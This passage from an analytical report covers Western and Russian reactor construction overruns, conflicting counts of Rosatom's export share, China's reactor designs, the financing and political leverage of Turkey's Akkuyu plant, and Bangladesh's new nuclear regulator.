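The design was not finished when the utilities signed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had certified a version in 2006, but Westinghouse kept changing it, partly because the outer building now had to withstand the impact of an airliner. The commission approved the revised version in December 2011, more than three years after the signing. Certification covers the features that matter for safety, but a construction crew also needs drawings that show where each steel bar and pipe support goes. Westinghouse was still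 producing and correcting those drawings while the crews worked. If the work departed from the licensed design, the owners might have to ask the regulator to amend the licence. Vogtle's owners had to do so before the foundation was poured, because the reinforcing steel did not match what the regulator had approved.

The modules were supposed to shorten construction by moving slow, expensive work from the site to a factory. Shaw built them in Lake Charles, Louisiana, at a factory where few workers had nuclear experience. Many modules arrived late, with faulty welds or missing paperwork, and the builders finished some of them on site. Hibbs lists Shaw's failure to deliver components to specification among the causes of the overruns.

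The contracts fixed much of the price, so the utilities and the builders went to court over who should pay. In 2015 Westinghouse tried to end the dispute by buying the construction business, which by then belonged to Chicago Bridge & Iron, and settling with the utilities. The settlement gave the South Carolina owners an option to fix the price of the remaining work, which they exercised in 2016. Westinghouse, mainly a designer and fuel supplier, had now accepted most of the construction risk on four unfinished reactors. Within a year it found that the reactors would cost billions of dollars more than it had assumed. Toshiba wrote off more than $6 billion, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

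Bankruptcy freed Westinghouse from the fixed prices, so the owners had to decide whether to continue at their own expense. The South Carolina owners gave up in July 2017, after spending about $9 billion on two reactors that have never produced electricity. The owners of Vogtle hired a new construction manager and continued. Unlike the South Carolina project, Vogtle had federal loan guarantees, which eventually came to $12 billion. Its owners also had a state regulator willing to let Georgia Power charge its customers for much of the overrun.

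China ordered four AP1000s in 2007 and started construction in 2009. All four were operating by January 2019, four to five years late, and the coolant pumps caused much of the delay. Even with an experienced workforce and several other reactors under way, China lost years to an immature design. A first AP1000 would probably have been late anywhere, but lost skills and badly divided responsibility made the American ones much later and more expensive.

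### Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3

Europe had restarted reactor construction earlier and made some of the same mistakes. Framatome and Siemens had designed the EPR, a reactor of about 1,600 megawatts with four separate sets of safety equipment and a structure under the vessel to catch a molten core. In 2001 the French state merged its reactor and fuel companies into Areva, which needed a first customer for the EPR. In December 2003 the Finnish utility TVO ordered one from Areva and Siemens for its Olkiluoto site, under a fixed-price turnkey contract of about €3 billion.

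Areva had little experience of managing the construction of a whole plant. In France, EDF had managed the construction of its own plants, and Framatome had supplied the reactor and its main cooling system. At Olkiluoto, Areva was responsible for nearly everything, including concrete and subcontractors. The detailed design was far from complete when work began in 2005. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, found problems with the concrete in the base slab and with welds on the steel lining of the containment building. Areva had to remake some of the main coolant pipes. It then spent years trying to convince STUK that the safety controls were independent enough of the systems that run the plant day to day.

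Finland's reactor was finished fourteen years late. TVO and the vendors claimed billions of euros from each other before the vendors agreed in 2018 to pay TVO €450 million. Estimates of the total cost are around €11 billion, but TVO's share was less than €6 billion, which is rather cheap by the standards of Western projects. Most of the rest fell on the vendors, and so in the end largely on French taxpayers.

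EDF was building the Flamanville reactor in Normandy for itself, so the form of an export contract cannot explain the project's problems. It began construction in December 2007 and expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. In a 2019 review for EDF and the government, Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, concluded that this estimate had been unrealistic, that the design studies were barely advanced when work started, and that the industry had lost skills since its last reactor. The steel in the top and bottom of the reactor vessel, from a French forge, contained too much carbon in places. Welds on the main steam pipes fell short of the required quality, and EDF had to use robots to repair several that were between the two containment walls.

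| Plant | Construction began | Planned start-up | Actual start-up | First estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | 2005 | 2009 | 2023 | about €3 billion | about €11 billion, including the vendors' losses |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | 2007 | 2012 | December 2024 (first power to the grid) | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, without financing |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia (AP1000) | 2013 | 2016 and 2017 | 2023 and 2024 | about $14 billion | about $35 billion, with financing |
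| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina (AP1000) | 2013 | 2016 and 2019 | abandoned 2017 | about $10 billion | about $9 billion spent |

Areva could not survive this as an independent company. It lost almost €5 billion in 2014 alone, partly on a bad investment in uranium mines. In 2017 the French state put in about €4.5 billion, and EDF then took over the reactor business, which went back to its old name, Framatome.

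Western companies lost the reactor export market mostly through commercial failure, although officials describe it as the West abandoning exports. The companies took orders at prices they could not meet and then ran out of money or customers. The American and French governments wanted the plants built, and the utilities that ordered them wanted to run them. Italy and Germany did renounce nuclear power, and as a result the European industry lost a large market and, eventually, Siemens.

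Western and Russian reactor projects both run late. The sixteen reactors that joined the world's grids from 2023 to 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build, and none was ready on its original date, according to LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an annual industry survey. Rosatom's first unit at Akkuyu in Turkey slipped from 2023 to 2026, and its Paks II project in Hungary is more than a decade late. But Rosatom's owner can absorb the losses, and Rosatom has had steady work at home. Hibbs points out that Russian and Chinese industry built scores of domestic reactors during the two decades when Western vendors had almost stopped building.

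### Would Russia have won anyway?

In *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, the political scientists Nicholas Miller and Tristan Volpe give an explanation that depends much less on Western mistakes. They argue that Russia had a stronger motive than the United States to sell reactors and a political system better suited to financing the sales.

The motive for exporting reactors depends on the distribution of power. During the Cold War, both superpowers used reactor exports to help keep allies and win over neutral countries. After 1991, the United States had no equal and less need to court other countries. A rival that resented American dominance could not safely challenge it by force, so it had reason to seek influence peacefully. Selling nuclear plants is a good way to do this because it is legal under international rules and ties the buyer to the seller for decades.

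The political system determines whether a government can act on the motive. Vendors need cheap finance, protection from losses and support through long periods without orders. An authoritarian leader can provide these with little opposition from voters, protesters or a legislature. A democratic leader who wants to provide them may face opposition from the legislature, as Carter and Reagan both did from Congress. Under Reagan, the United States had to turn to France to supply fuel to both India and South Africa.

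Miller and Volpe tested this by comparing American and Soviet or Russian reactor exports from 1953 to 2018 with leaders' stated reasons for their export policies and the strength of opposition at home. The Soviet case is more informative because the political system changed. Before 1985 opponents of nuclear power could hardly speak in public, and the Soviet Union overtook the United States as an exporter in the 1980s. Then Gorbachev loosened controls, and protests stopped the industry's expansion. The Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, but large protests in Ukraine began only in 1989, when Gorbachev removed the republic's hardline leader. This suggests that the accident could do the industry much harm only once the political system had opened up.

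State support returned under Putin. In 2006 the government set aside $54 billion for the nuclear industry, including $17 billion towards 12 reactors abroad. A year later it made Rosatom a state corporation that could deal with foreign governments much as a ministry would. Russian officials aimed to build 20 to 25 per cent of the world's new reactors. From 1990 to 2020 Russia exported 16 power reactors and the United States exported 6.

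Miller and Volpe's argument about political systems is more convincing than their argument about the distribution of power. They treat the United States as the lone superpower from 1991 to 2014, yet they describe Russia's reactor sales to Iran and China in the 1990s as mainly a search for money. Russia's strategic push began around 1999, with NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and Putin's rise to power. The distribution of power had not changed by then, so it cannot explain the timing. Higher oil prices probably mattered as well, because they gave the Russian state money to lend. The evidence on political systems is also ambiguous, because the Soviet nuclear industry declined while the country was both becoming more open and running out of money.

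The study also compares only two countries. It leaves out China, whose political system did not change while it was exporting reactors. France is hard to classify because it is a democracy with a state-controlled vendor. Miller and Volpe expect such countries to do better than those with private vendors but worse than autocracies, and France roughly fits that prediction. The French state saved its reactor builder after Olkiluoto, while Westinghouse went through bankruptcy, but state ownership did not get either European plant finished on time.

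If they are broadly right, Russia might have gained much of the market even if the West had kept building. Many of its customers could not have afforded a plant on ordinary terms. Russia lent Bangladesh 90 per cent of the cost of its plant, repayable over 28 years at no more than 4 per cent interest, and offered Egypt similar terms. Hibbs notes that Western vendors cannot match such offers because their governments follow common rules on export credit. Westinghouse would therefore have had no comparable loan to offer these customers even if it had finished every project on time. Miller and Volpe cite a view that Russia helped to create the market that emerged after 2005 by making reactors look affordable to countries such as Turkey and Vietnam.

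Western construction failures probably lost the West orders in richer countries such as Hungary and Finland, but rather few in Bangladesh or Egypt. Hungary had American and French alternatives to Rosatom, and Finland's Fennovoima had talked to Areva and Toshiba before it chose a Russian reactor in 2013. *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes part of Russia's good reputation among buyers to the overruns at Olkiluoto and Flamanville. By Miller and Volpe's account, cheap Russian finance was decisive in the Finnish deal too, but the unfinished EPR at Olkiluoto also gave Finland an obvious reason to try another supplier.

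### Counting reactor exports

The figures often cited for Russian dominance differ widely, though they can all be true at once. Rosatom claims nearly 90 per cent of the export market. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports*, from OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies Russia and its neighbours, dismisses this as a boast, noting that by the end of 2025 Rosatom had agreements for 22 reactors in seven countries, while 60 to 70 were under construction worldwide. *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, credits Rosatom with almost twice as many reactors as OSW does. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, reports in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) that 94 per cent of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

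| Figure | What it counts | Includes building at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom: nearly 90 per cent | Rosatom's share of reactors that vendors are building outside their own countries, as far as one can tell | No |
| OSW: 22 reactors | Reactors that Rosatom has agreements to build abroad | No |
| OSW: 60 to 70 reactors | Everything under construction in the world | Yes |
| CSIS: 20 reactors | Russian reactors under active construction abroad | No |
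| TASS: 41 reactors in 11 countries | Rosatom's foreign projects, apparently including some it has only agreed | No |
| IEA: 94 per cent | Construction starts in a decade, by the origin of the design | Yes |

OSW's 22 is about a third of its 60 to 70, but this does not refute Rosatom, because the larger number includes reactors that countries are building for themselves. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026), from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey by independent analysts, allows a fairer comparison. On 1 January 2026 there were 66 reactors under construction, 36 of them Chinese projects at home. Russia was building 20 abroad, France was building two at Hinkley Point in England, and China was building one in Pakistan. No other country was building abroad, so Russia's share of the exports was 20 out of 23, or 87 per cent.

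Putin has given almost the same share as the survey, though both of his numbers are higher. According to ПРАЙМ's *"Росатом" строит 28 энергоблоков из 32 создаваемых в мире* (2026), a report from a Russian business news agency, he said in October 2026 that Rosatom was building 28 of the 32 units (87.5 per cent) that "third countries" were building around the world. He seems to have meant units built by foreign suppliers. Rosatom's claim is accurate for exports now under construction, and OSW is right only that Rosatom is not building 90 per cent of the world's reactors.

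OSW counts 22 reactors and CSIS counts 20 because OSW includes units that are under contract but not yet under construction. In July 2025 the *Russia* page of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body, listed 19 reactors that match Rosatom's foreign projects: four each in China, Egypt, India and Turkey, two in Bangladesh and one in Iran. It also listed a Russian-type unit in Slovakia, begun in 1985, that is not one of Rosatom's export projects. In February 2026 Rosatom poured the first concrete in Hungary, which brings the 19 to CSIS's 20. OSW's other two are most likely the second new units in Hungary and Iran, which had contracts but no active construction.

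Larger figures include more future projects. The projects TASS describes alongside its 41 range from a finished plant in Belarus to one in Iran that the two governments have only agreed to build. In www1.ru's *Rosatom launches global construction* (2026), published in May, Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, says it has contracts for about 40 units abroad, and the article counts 26 of them as under construction. By August, Likhachev put the number under construction at 28. Aris (2026) reports in *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more* that these included small and medium units in nine countries, with agreements for a further 17. Four planned units in Uzbekistan and one in Belarus would account for most of the difference from OSW's 22.

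The 2026 edition of the Status Report found that Rosatom was building 28 of the 73 reactors under construction worldwide on 1 July, including units in Russia. Only 21 of the 28 were abroad, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Untersuchung*, a German news agency report. That was up from 20, probably because construction formally began in Uzbekistan in June.

Counts of reactor construction starts in 2025 differ by source. The IEA counted ten. The Status Report first counted eleven, including one in South Korea. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) also counted eleven, but with two in Russia and none in South Korea. The Status Report's later edition included all of these starts, for a total of twelve. World totals for reactors under construction also vary with what is counted. The Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* includes suspended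 projects in Brazil, Japan and Ukraine.

Russia's share of reactors under construction abroad can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of its strength. Reactors leave the count when they are finished, so late projects keep a vendor in it longer. South Korea's four reactors in the United Arab Emirates and Westinghouse's four in China no longer count because they now produce electricity. Russia is less dominant over a longer period. Of 33 foreign-built reactors begun between 2000 and the early 2020s, Miller and Volpe credit 19 to Russia and China together and 4 to the United States.

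The count also ignores differences in how much control Russia has over each project. In China, Rosatom supplies the part of the plant that contains the reactor and oversees its construction, while CNNC is responsible for the rest. China pays for the units, runs them and makes their fuel under a Russian licence. Local companies did about 75 per cent of the work on the earlier units Rosatom completed there. The four Chinese reactors in the count give Moscow much less control than the four in Turkey, which Rosatom will own.

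Reactors under construction also reflect past buying decisions, and most of Rosatom's current work comes from agreements about ten years old. OSW found no binding Rosatom contract for a new foreign project in the past five years, while CSIS counts one, in Uzbekistan, signed in 2024. Russia's share of recent orders would be lower than its share of construction, because the construction figures exclude the newest Western and South Korean sales in Europe, which have not reached that stage.

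### Chinese reactors at home and abroad

The IEA's 94 per cent is the easiest of these figures to misread, because most of it is China building reactors for itself. *Russia and China dominate global nuclear power construction* (Aris, 2026) makes this mistake. It notes that Moscow or Beijing led or financed more than 57 of the 63 reactors begun in the past decade, then reports analysts' view that both governments use nuclear exports as instruments of foreign policy. That view may well be right, but the 57 include China's domestic reactors and so do not measure exports.

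The Status Report lists 51 reactor construction starts from 2020 to 2025, 35 of them in China. Rosatom supplied four of those 35, and China supplied the other 31 itself. Chinese companies started one reactor abroad in the same period, in Pakistan, which has also bought every power reactor China has completed abroad.

Chinese ambitions have been much larger. In 2017 Hibbs reported a CNNC forecast that by 2030 China would build nearly a third of the roughly one hundred reactors exported worldwide, beginning with projects in Algeria, Argentina, Ghana, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. Of these countries, only Pakistan has a Chinese reactor in operation or under construction. China may still become a larger exporter. Kazakhstan has chosen CNNC to lead two further projects after giving its first plant to Rosatom, and Turkey is considering a Chinese vendor for its third site. For now,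 though, China is level with or behind France in number of exports, even with the French industry in its present condition.

China's reactor designs draw on a good deal of foreign engineering. The French 900-megawatt reactor was developed from an American one that Framatome had built under licence from Westinghouse. Framatome sold China two of the French reactors for Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, which began operating in 1994, and then two more for the neighbouring Ling Ao site. Chinese engineers developed a series of larger reactors from them. CNNC and its rival China General Nuclear later merged two designs from this line into the Hualong One, now China's main export model. According to Chinascope, six Hualong Ones were operating in China and two in Pakistan, and most of the reactors that China started in 2025 were of this type.

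Another family of Chinese reactors comes more directly from Westinghouse. The 2007 sale of four AP1000s included a transfer of the technology behind them, and China has since built its own version, the CAP1000, and developed a larger one. Miller and Volpe think Westinghouse undercut American advantages by agreeing to the transfer. The company had little choice if it wanted the order, and without the order the AP1000 might have had no working example before Vogtle. But Westinghouse had been counting on work from many more Chinese reactors, and most of that work went to Chinese suppliers.

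The French and American origins of China's reactor designs give the French and American governments little direct control. The Trump administration cut off most American nuclear exports to China in 2018, but China kept building reactors. The designs also brought Western engineering practice, including safety analysis that French and American regulators had reviewed, and Chinese engineers and regulators learned their work partly from it. Some of that practice now reaches Pakistan with the Hualong One, although no French or American vendor took part in the sale.

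## Akkuyu in Turkey: a plant that Russia finances, owns and runs

At Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, Rosatom is building four VVER-1200 reactors with Russian money. It will own the plant, run it for about 60 years and sell the electricity. Rosatom has no other build-own-operate (BOO) project, so Akkuyu is the place to look for evidence of whether ownership gives a supplier power over its customer.

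### Four failed tenders

Turkey spent more than thirty years trying to buy a nuclear plant before it turned to Russia. It held tenders in 1977, 1982 and 1996 and cancelled all three, according to IFLR's *Nuclear power developments*. Money was a recurring problem. In its booklet *Türkiye'nin Nükleer Santral Projeleri* (2016), the Turkish energy ministry blames financial and political reasons for the end of the first attempt in 1979. In the 1980s Turkey asked vendors to pay for the plant themselves and recover the cost by running it, much as Rosatom later agreed to do. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited was willing, but its backers wanted a guarantee from the Turkish treasury, and Turkey refused. The government dropped the third tender in 2000, during an austerity programme.

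A fourth tender, in 2008, attracted one bid, from a Russian-led group that at first asked for about 21 US cents per kilowatt-hour. In November 2009 the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, suspended parts of the tender rules, and the tender failed too.

The government then negotiated directly with Moscow, and the two countries signed a treaty in May 2010. The foreign affairs committee of the Turkish parliament, the TBMM, summarised it in *Türkiye Cumhuriyeti Hükümeti ile Rusya Federasyonu Hükümeti Arasında Türkiye Cumhuriyetinde Akkuyu Sahasında* (2010). Two opposition members, Şükrü Elekdağ and Onur Öymen, dissented, complaining that the treaty bypassed the court's ruling. They also cited a 2007 Turkish law that required a reactor design to have run for at least five years in the vendor's own country. Nobody had yet finished building a VVER-1200, so Turkey abandoned a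 sensible safety condition three years after setting it, when the only remaining seller could not meet it.

### What the 2010 agreement gave each side

Russia took on more of the burden as the talks went on. *Putin Approves Draft Russia-Turkey Cooperation Agreement* (Dalton, 2009) describes a draft under which Turkey would have put up 25 per cent of the capital and lent money for the work of Turkish contractors. Under the final agreement, Turkey supplied the land free of charge and promised to buy some of the electricity. A project company, now called Akkuyu Nükleer, is responsible for all the financing and bears all the financial risk. It must also pay for waste management and dismantling the plant. After 15 years it owes the Turkish government 20 per cent of its net profit for as long as the plant runs.

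The company was wholly Russian at the start, and Rosatom may sell up to 49 per cent of it. OSW describes any sale as being at Russia's discretion, and the TBMM committee understood that the distribution of shares would always need the consent of both states, so Turkey cannot make Rosatom sell but can block a buyer. In 2017 three Turkish construction groups agreed terms for the full 49 per cent. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rosatom would keep the other 51 per cent, but the deal fell through the following year. In November 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said he was discussing a stake with the Turkish energy ministry, Turkish companies and companies from third countries, according to Hür Haber's *Türkiye'nin 70 yıllık hayali gerçeğe dönüşüyor!* (2026). He added that Ankara would have to approve the outcome.

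Rosatom supplies the fuel. The agreement leaves the return of used fuel to Russia to a separate arrangement, so take-back, supposedly a major attraction of Russian reactors, is possible but not guaranteed. An opposition-affiliated news agency has reported plans for a waste store near Ankara, though Fakti.bg's *Turkeys first nuclear power plant undergoes intensive testing* notes that the government has not confirmed them. Russia did not need to add much on nonproliferation because Turkey had joined the NPT in 1980 and brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2001.

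Turkey also wanted to learn how to run reactors. By early 2016 it had 307 students at MEPhI, a nuclear university in Moscow, and planned to send 600 in all. But the agreement requires the plant's owner to employ Turkish staff only as far as circumstances allow, and engineers trained in Moscow to work for a Russian operator may not be much use to a Turkish regulator.

The energy ministry points out that Turkey's nuclear authority licenses any reactor on Turkish soil, whoever owns it, and can restrict its operation or suspend its licence. OSW's claim that a BOO reactor is effectively beyond the host government's control is therefore right only about commercial decisions. However, the authority may have lacked the means to use its legal powers. When IAEA experts reviewed Turkey's preparations in 2013, one of the problems they wanted fixed was that procurement law prevented the authority from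 hiring outside consultants.

### The price of the electricity and the cost of delay

The plant should generate about 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year. For 15 years, Turkey must buy 70 per cent of the output of the first two reactors and 30 per cent of the output of the other two, at an average price of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Units 1 and 2 | Units 3 and 4 | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
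| Yearly output | 17.5 TWh | 17.5 TWh | 35 TWh |
| Share Turkey must buy | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Guaranteed purchase per year | 12.25 TWh | 5.25 TWh | 17.5 TWh |
| Guaranteed income per year | $1.5 billion | $0.65 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Guaranteed income over 15 years | $22.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $32.4 billion |

Turkey's Chamber of Electrical Engineers estimated a much larger bill in its magazine, $51 billion for 415 TWh (EMO, 2010). That amount of electricity would be nearly four-fifths of what the plant produces in 15 years. The chamber first published the estimate on the day of the signing, perhaps before it knew how the guarantee was split.

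The company has to sell the other half of its electricity on the Turkish market. At a plausible price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for that half, the whole plant would take in about $3.2 billion a year. Fuel would cost roughly $360 million of that, by the energy ministry's estimates. At best, Rosatom would need seven years of full operation to earn back $20 billion, the original cost estimate, and considerably longer after paying for interest, staff and repairs. Calea Europeană's *Prima centrală nucleară a Turciei, construită de Rusia, se apropie de operaționalizare* reports that the Turkish energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, said the cost has since passed $20 billion because of the pandemic and more expensive materials.

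Delay is expensive for Russia. Each year that the first reactor is late postpones about $760 million of guaranteed income. Rosatom still receives the full 15 years of income, because the period begins only when a reactor starts up, but until then it has billions of dollars in a plant that earns nothing. At 5 per cent interest, $20 billion costs $1 billion a year. The guaranteed price of 12.35 cents is also fixed in dollars, and it buys about a third less than when the two governments agreed on it in 2010, because American consumer prices have since risen by about half.

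A delay at Akkuyu costs Turkey less than it costs Russia. The energy ministry calculated in 2016 that replacing the plant's output with gas-fired power would require $3.6 billion of imported gas a year, or about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is slightly less than the price Turkey has promised to pay Rosatom for half of the output. On those figures, the delay costs Turkey little, although gas was much more expensive in 2022, when the ministry had expected the first reactor to be running. Russia is also Turkey's largest gas supplier, so it recovers a little of its own loss through gas sales.

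The Turkish treasury owes Rosatom nothing until the plant supplies electricity, whereas a government that borrows to buy a plant, as Bangladesh did, owes the money whether or not the plant works. The company must make up any shortfall in the electricity it has promised, but Elekdağ and Öymen could find no penalty for failing to do so, which worried them.

### Late, over budget and nearly finished

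In 2011 the plan was to start up the first reactor in 2018, according to Cumhuriyet Enerji (2011). Construction began only in 2018, and Rosatom and the Turkish government then aimed to start the reactor in October 2023, the centenary of the Turkish republic. But the treaty allowed seven years from the issue of all construction permits, which meant 2025.

In 2019 Turkish newspapers reported that inspectors from the nuclear authority had found cracks in the concrete foundation of the first unit in 2018. The builders broke up the affected parts and poured them again, and reportedly had to repeat the repair when new cracks appeared. Also in 2018, the government moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Authority, because the old body had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Turkish inspectors were evidently able to find a defect and make a Russian owner redo the work. It is harder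 to know how many defects they missed, and the public has seen very little of what they wrote.

In July 2022 Akkuyu Nükleer dismissed its main contractor, a joint venture between the Russian company Titan-2 and the Turkish company IC İçtaş. It gave the remaining work to TSM Enerji, as Daily Sabah's *Russia signs new construction deal for Turkey's 1st nuclear plant* (2022) reported. TSM Enerji's owners were Russian. IC İçtaş fought the dismissal, President Erdoğan raised it with Putin, and in September the companies reached a settlement that brought IC İçtaş back. OSW cites the dismissal as proof of how little influence Turkey has over the project, but Turkey got its way through its president even though it had no contractual right to choose the builder.

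Western sanctions on Russia caused longer delays. Siemens Energy needed a German export permit to supply switchgear, the equipment that connects the plant to the grid. The German government took so long over the application that Rosatom ordered replacements from China, according to CSIS. Germany can no longer delay the plant by holding up this equipment, because Rosatom now has a Chinese supplier.

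The United States put pressure on the project through banks, and JP Morgan froze $2 billion meant for construction. Russia and Turkey looked for ways to avoid dollars. One was for Turkey to pay what it owed for Russian gas directly into Akkuyu Nükleer's account in Turkey, so that the money never had to leave the country. In autumn 2025, after Ankara had pleaded that the plant was important to its energy security, Washington exempted the project from the sanctions, and Moscow welcomed what it called a "special payment corridor". It is less clear what has become of the frozen $2 billion. In December 2025 Bayraktar announced $9 billion of new Russian finance, which Calea Europeană, citing Reuters, says is for 2026 and 2027.

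The first reactor is now close to starting. In June 2026 Rosatom planned to run the hot tests in July and load fuel in the autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP's Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). The tests, which bring the reactor to working temperature and pressure with dummy fuel inside, did not begin until November. World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026) explains that the regulator must then inspect the unit before deciding whether to permit real fuel. Rosatom hopes to load it in December and produce the first electricity in January or February, according to Sputnik's *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026), a Russian state media report. This may be optimistic, as loading in December could mean no electricity until March, according to Azernews' *Akkuyu NPP nears first electricity as Türkiye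 prepares to load nuclear fuel* (2026). Commercial operation would follow later in 2027, and Likhachev wants all four units running by 2030.

### Who has leverage over whom?

Elekdağ and Öymen objected in 2010 that Turkey already bought 64 per cent of its gas from Russia and was about to add Russian nuclear power. The energy ministry replied that Akkuyu would reduce the need for Russian gas. Both had a point, because the plant replaces one Russian import with another. Reactor fuel is easier to store than gas, and a country can keep a year or more of it on site. But Turkey can't look for another fuel supplier, as other owners of Russian reactors can, because under the build-own-operate (BOO) model a Russian company buys Akkuyu's fuel.

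Russia could use the plant against Turkey by shutting it down, which would take away about 10 per cent of the country's electricity, or 2 to 2.5 per cent while only one reactor is running. That would hurt Turkey, but Russia would forgo more than $2 billion a year and would probably never sell another reactor under BOO. Turkey could respond by suspending the licence or refusing to pay. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. The host has to offer good terms before the investor has spent anything, but it can ask for more once the plant is built because the investor cannot take it away.

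Erdoğan seems to have understood this early. In October 2015, after Russian aircraft violated Turkish airspace, he said that somebody else could build Akkuyu if the Russians did not, and that Russia had already put $3 billion into it. Turkey shot down a Russian warplane the following month. Russia responded by banning Turkish fruit and vegetables and stopping charter flights, but it did not cancel the plant. The sanctions did real damage to Turkey, and Erdoğan expressed regret in June 2016. This is only weak evidence about Akkuyu, since there was no reactor yet to switch off, but it does suggest that Russia had better ways to put pressure on Turkey.

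Turkey's record since 2022 is mixed. It remains in NATO, has sold armed drones to Ukraine and eventually approved the membership of Finland and Sweden. It has also refused to join the sanctions on Russia, though it has many reasons for this besides Akkuyu, including gas and trade. The best evidence that the plant has given Moscow some influence is the 2025 exemption. Without Russia needing to threaten anyone, Turkey, a NATO member, argued in Washington for loosening a sanction on Russia because it was holding up a power station Turkey wanted.

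Turkey's plans for further reactors are a better test of whether it feels tied to Russia. In November 2025 its state nuclear company signed a memorandum with the Korean utility KEPCO, according to the Turkish Ministry of Energy and Natural Resources' *Cooperation with South Korea on Nuclear Energy* (2025). A year later Bayraktar said that Turkey was talking to Canada and South Korea and expected to choose partners within months. Turkey has also discussed a plant in Thrace, in the north-west, with China. None of these talks has produced a contract, and Russia wants both of the new sites. Ankara also has an obvious interest in letting every bidder know about the others. Still, Turkey could hardly run such a competition if it were captive to Rosatom.

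The United States and Germany put considerable pressure on the Akkuyu project, though neither had sold Turkey a power reactor. But they used that pressure to make the war more expensive for Russia, and freezing a bank account does not improve the quality of the plant's construction.

### Why nobody has copied it

Rosatom's managers once expected build-own-operate (BOO) to become their standard offer, and Sergei Kiriyenko, who ran the company when it signed the Turkish deal, promoted it that way. The model depends on Rosatom's ability to combine construction, operation, fuel and finance. Modern Power Systems reported in 2010 that Rosatom's export managers attributed this ability to the corporation's integrated structure. But Egypt, Bangladesh and Hungary took Russian loans instead of choosing BOO, and will own their reactors.

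A loan is usually a better deal for Russia because the borrowing government has to repay it even if the plant runs badly or the price of electricity falls. At Akkuyu, Russia can rely only on the plant's earnings, half of which are not guaranteed. The failed share sale suggests that private investors did not find those terms attractive, at least as minority owners under Rosatom. Few other countries suit the build-own-operate (BOO) model. The buyer has to be short of capital but solvent enough to make a credible promise to buy electricity for 15 years, and it must be willing to let a foreign state own a large power station. Poorer countries tend to lack the credit, and richer ones tend not to accept the foreign ownership. In Finland, Rosatom settled for a minority stake.

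The Russian budget has also tightened. CSIS notes that Russia's oil and gas tax revenue in January 2026 was half what it had been a year earlier, and that Rosatom has refused to finance the small reactors it is to build in Uzbekistan. OSW thinks further decline would undermine the build-own-operate (BOO) model altogether.

Western vendors have also come close to the build-own-operate model. In 2013 Turkey signed an agreement with Japan for four Franco-Japanese reactors at Sinop, on the Black Sea. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Itochu and the French company Engie were to own 51 per cent of the plant and a Turkish state company the rest. The cost estimate then roughly doubled, and by the end of 2018 Itochu had left and the project had effectively ended. The foreign investors answered to shareholders and could withdraw before construction started. Rosatom, which is state-owned, could have carried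 on with Akkuyu even if it had made the same calculation.

In Britain, the French state utility EDF is building two reactors at Hinkley Point that it will mostly own and will run itself, which is effectively a build-own-operate (BOO) arrangement. But the British government guaranteed an inflation-linked price for all of the electricity for 35 years. Even so, the estimated cost has roughly doubled, and EDF's Chinese partner has declined to pay for the overrun. At Akkuyu, Russia accepted a guarantee that lasts less than half as long, covers half the output and has no protection against inflation. A commercial vendor would have been foolish to match that offer, and a Western government would have had to justify subsidising Turkey's electricity to its own taxpayers.

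## Rooppur and Ostrovets: safety oversight of Russian-built plants

Rosatom will run Akkuyu itself, but most buyers of Russian reactors intend to run them with their own staff under their own regulator. Bangladesh and Belarus have begun to do so. Each borrowed from Russia to buy two VVER-1200s, and neither had run a nuclear power plant before. They are therefore a fair test of whether Russian exports spread lax safety standards, as many Western experts fear.

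### A new regulator in Bangladesh

Before Rooppur, Bangladesh's only nuclear reactor was a small research reactor near Dhaka, and the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission both ran it and supervised its safety. Because the Commission was going to own the large power station at Rooppur, on the Padma river, parliament passed a law in 2012 to create a separate regulator, the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA). BAERA started work in 2013, two years after Rosatom signed its first agreement to build the plant. BAERA and the Commission both answer to the Minister of Science and Technology, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires effective separation between them.

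BAERA had never licensed a power reactor and received help from Russia, India and the IAEA. Rostekhnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, agreed in 2012 to advise on licensing and supervision and to train Bangladeshi staff, and its technical experts later helped review the licence documents. India's regulator signed a cooperation arrangement with BAERA in 2017. India runs Russian reactors at Kudankulam, so its inspectors had experience dealing with the vendor as a customer. The IAEA sent teams in 2011 and 2016 to review Bangladesh's preparations.

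Most of these advisers had some interest in the plant's success. Rostekhnadzor is separate from Rosatom, but both answer to the Russian government, which was lending the money. Indian companies became eligible for work at Rooppur under a three-way agreement in 2018. BAERA therefore learned much of its job from people who were unlikely to recommend stopping the project. Their advice may still have been sound, and the Russian inspectors who licensed the first VVER-1200 know the design as well as anyone.

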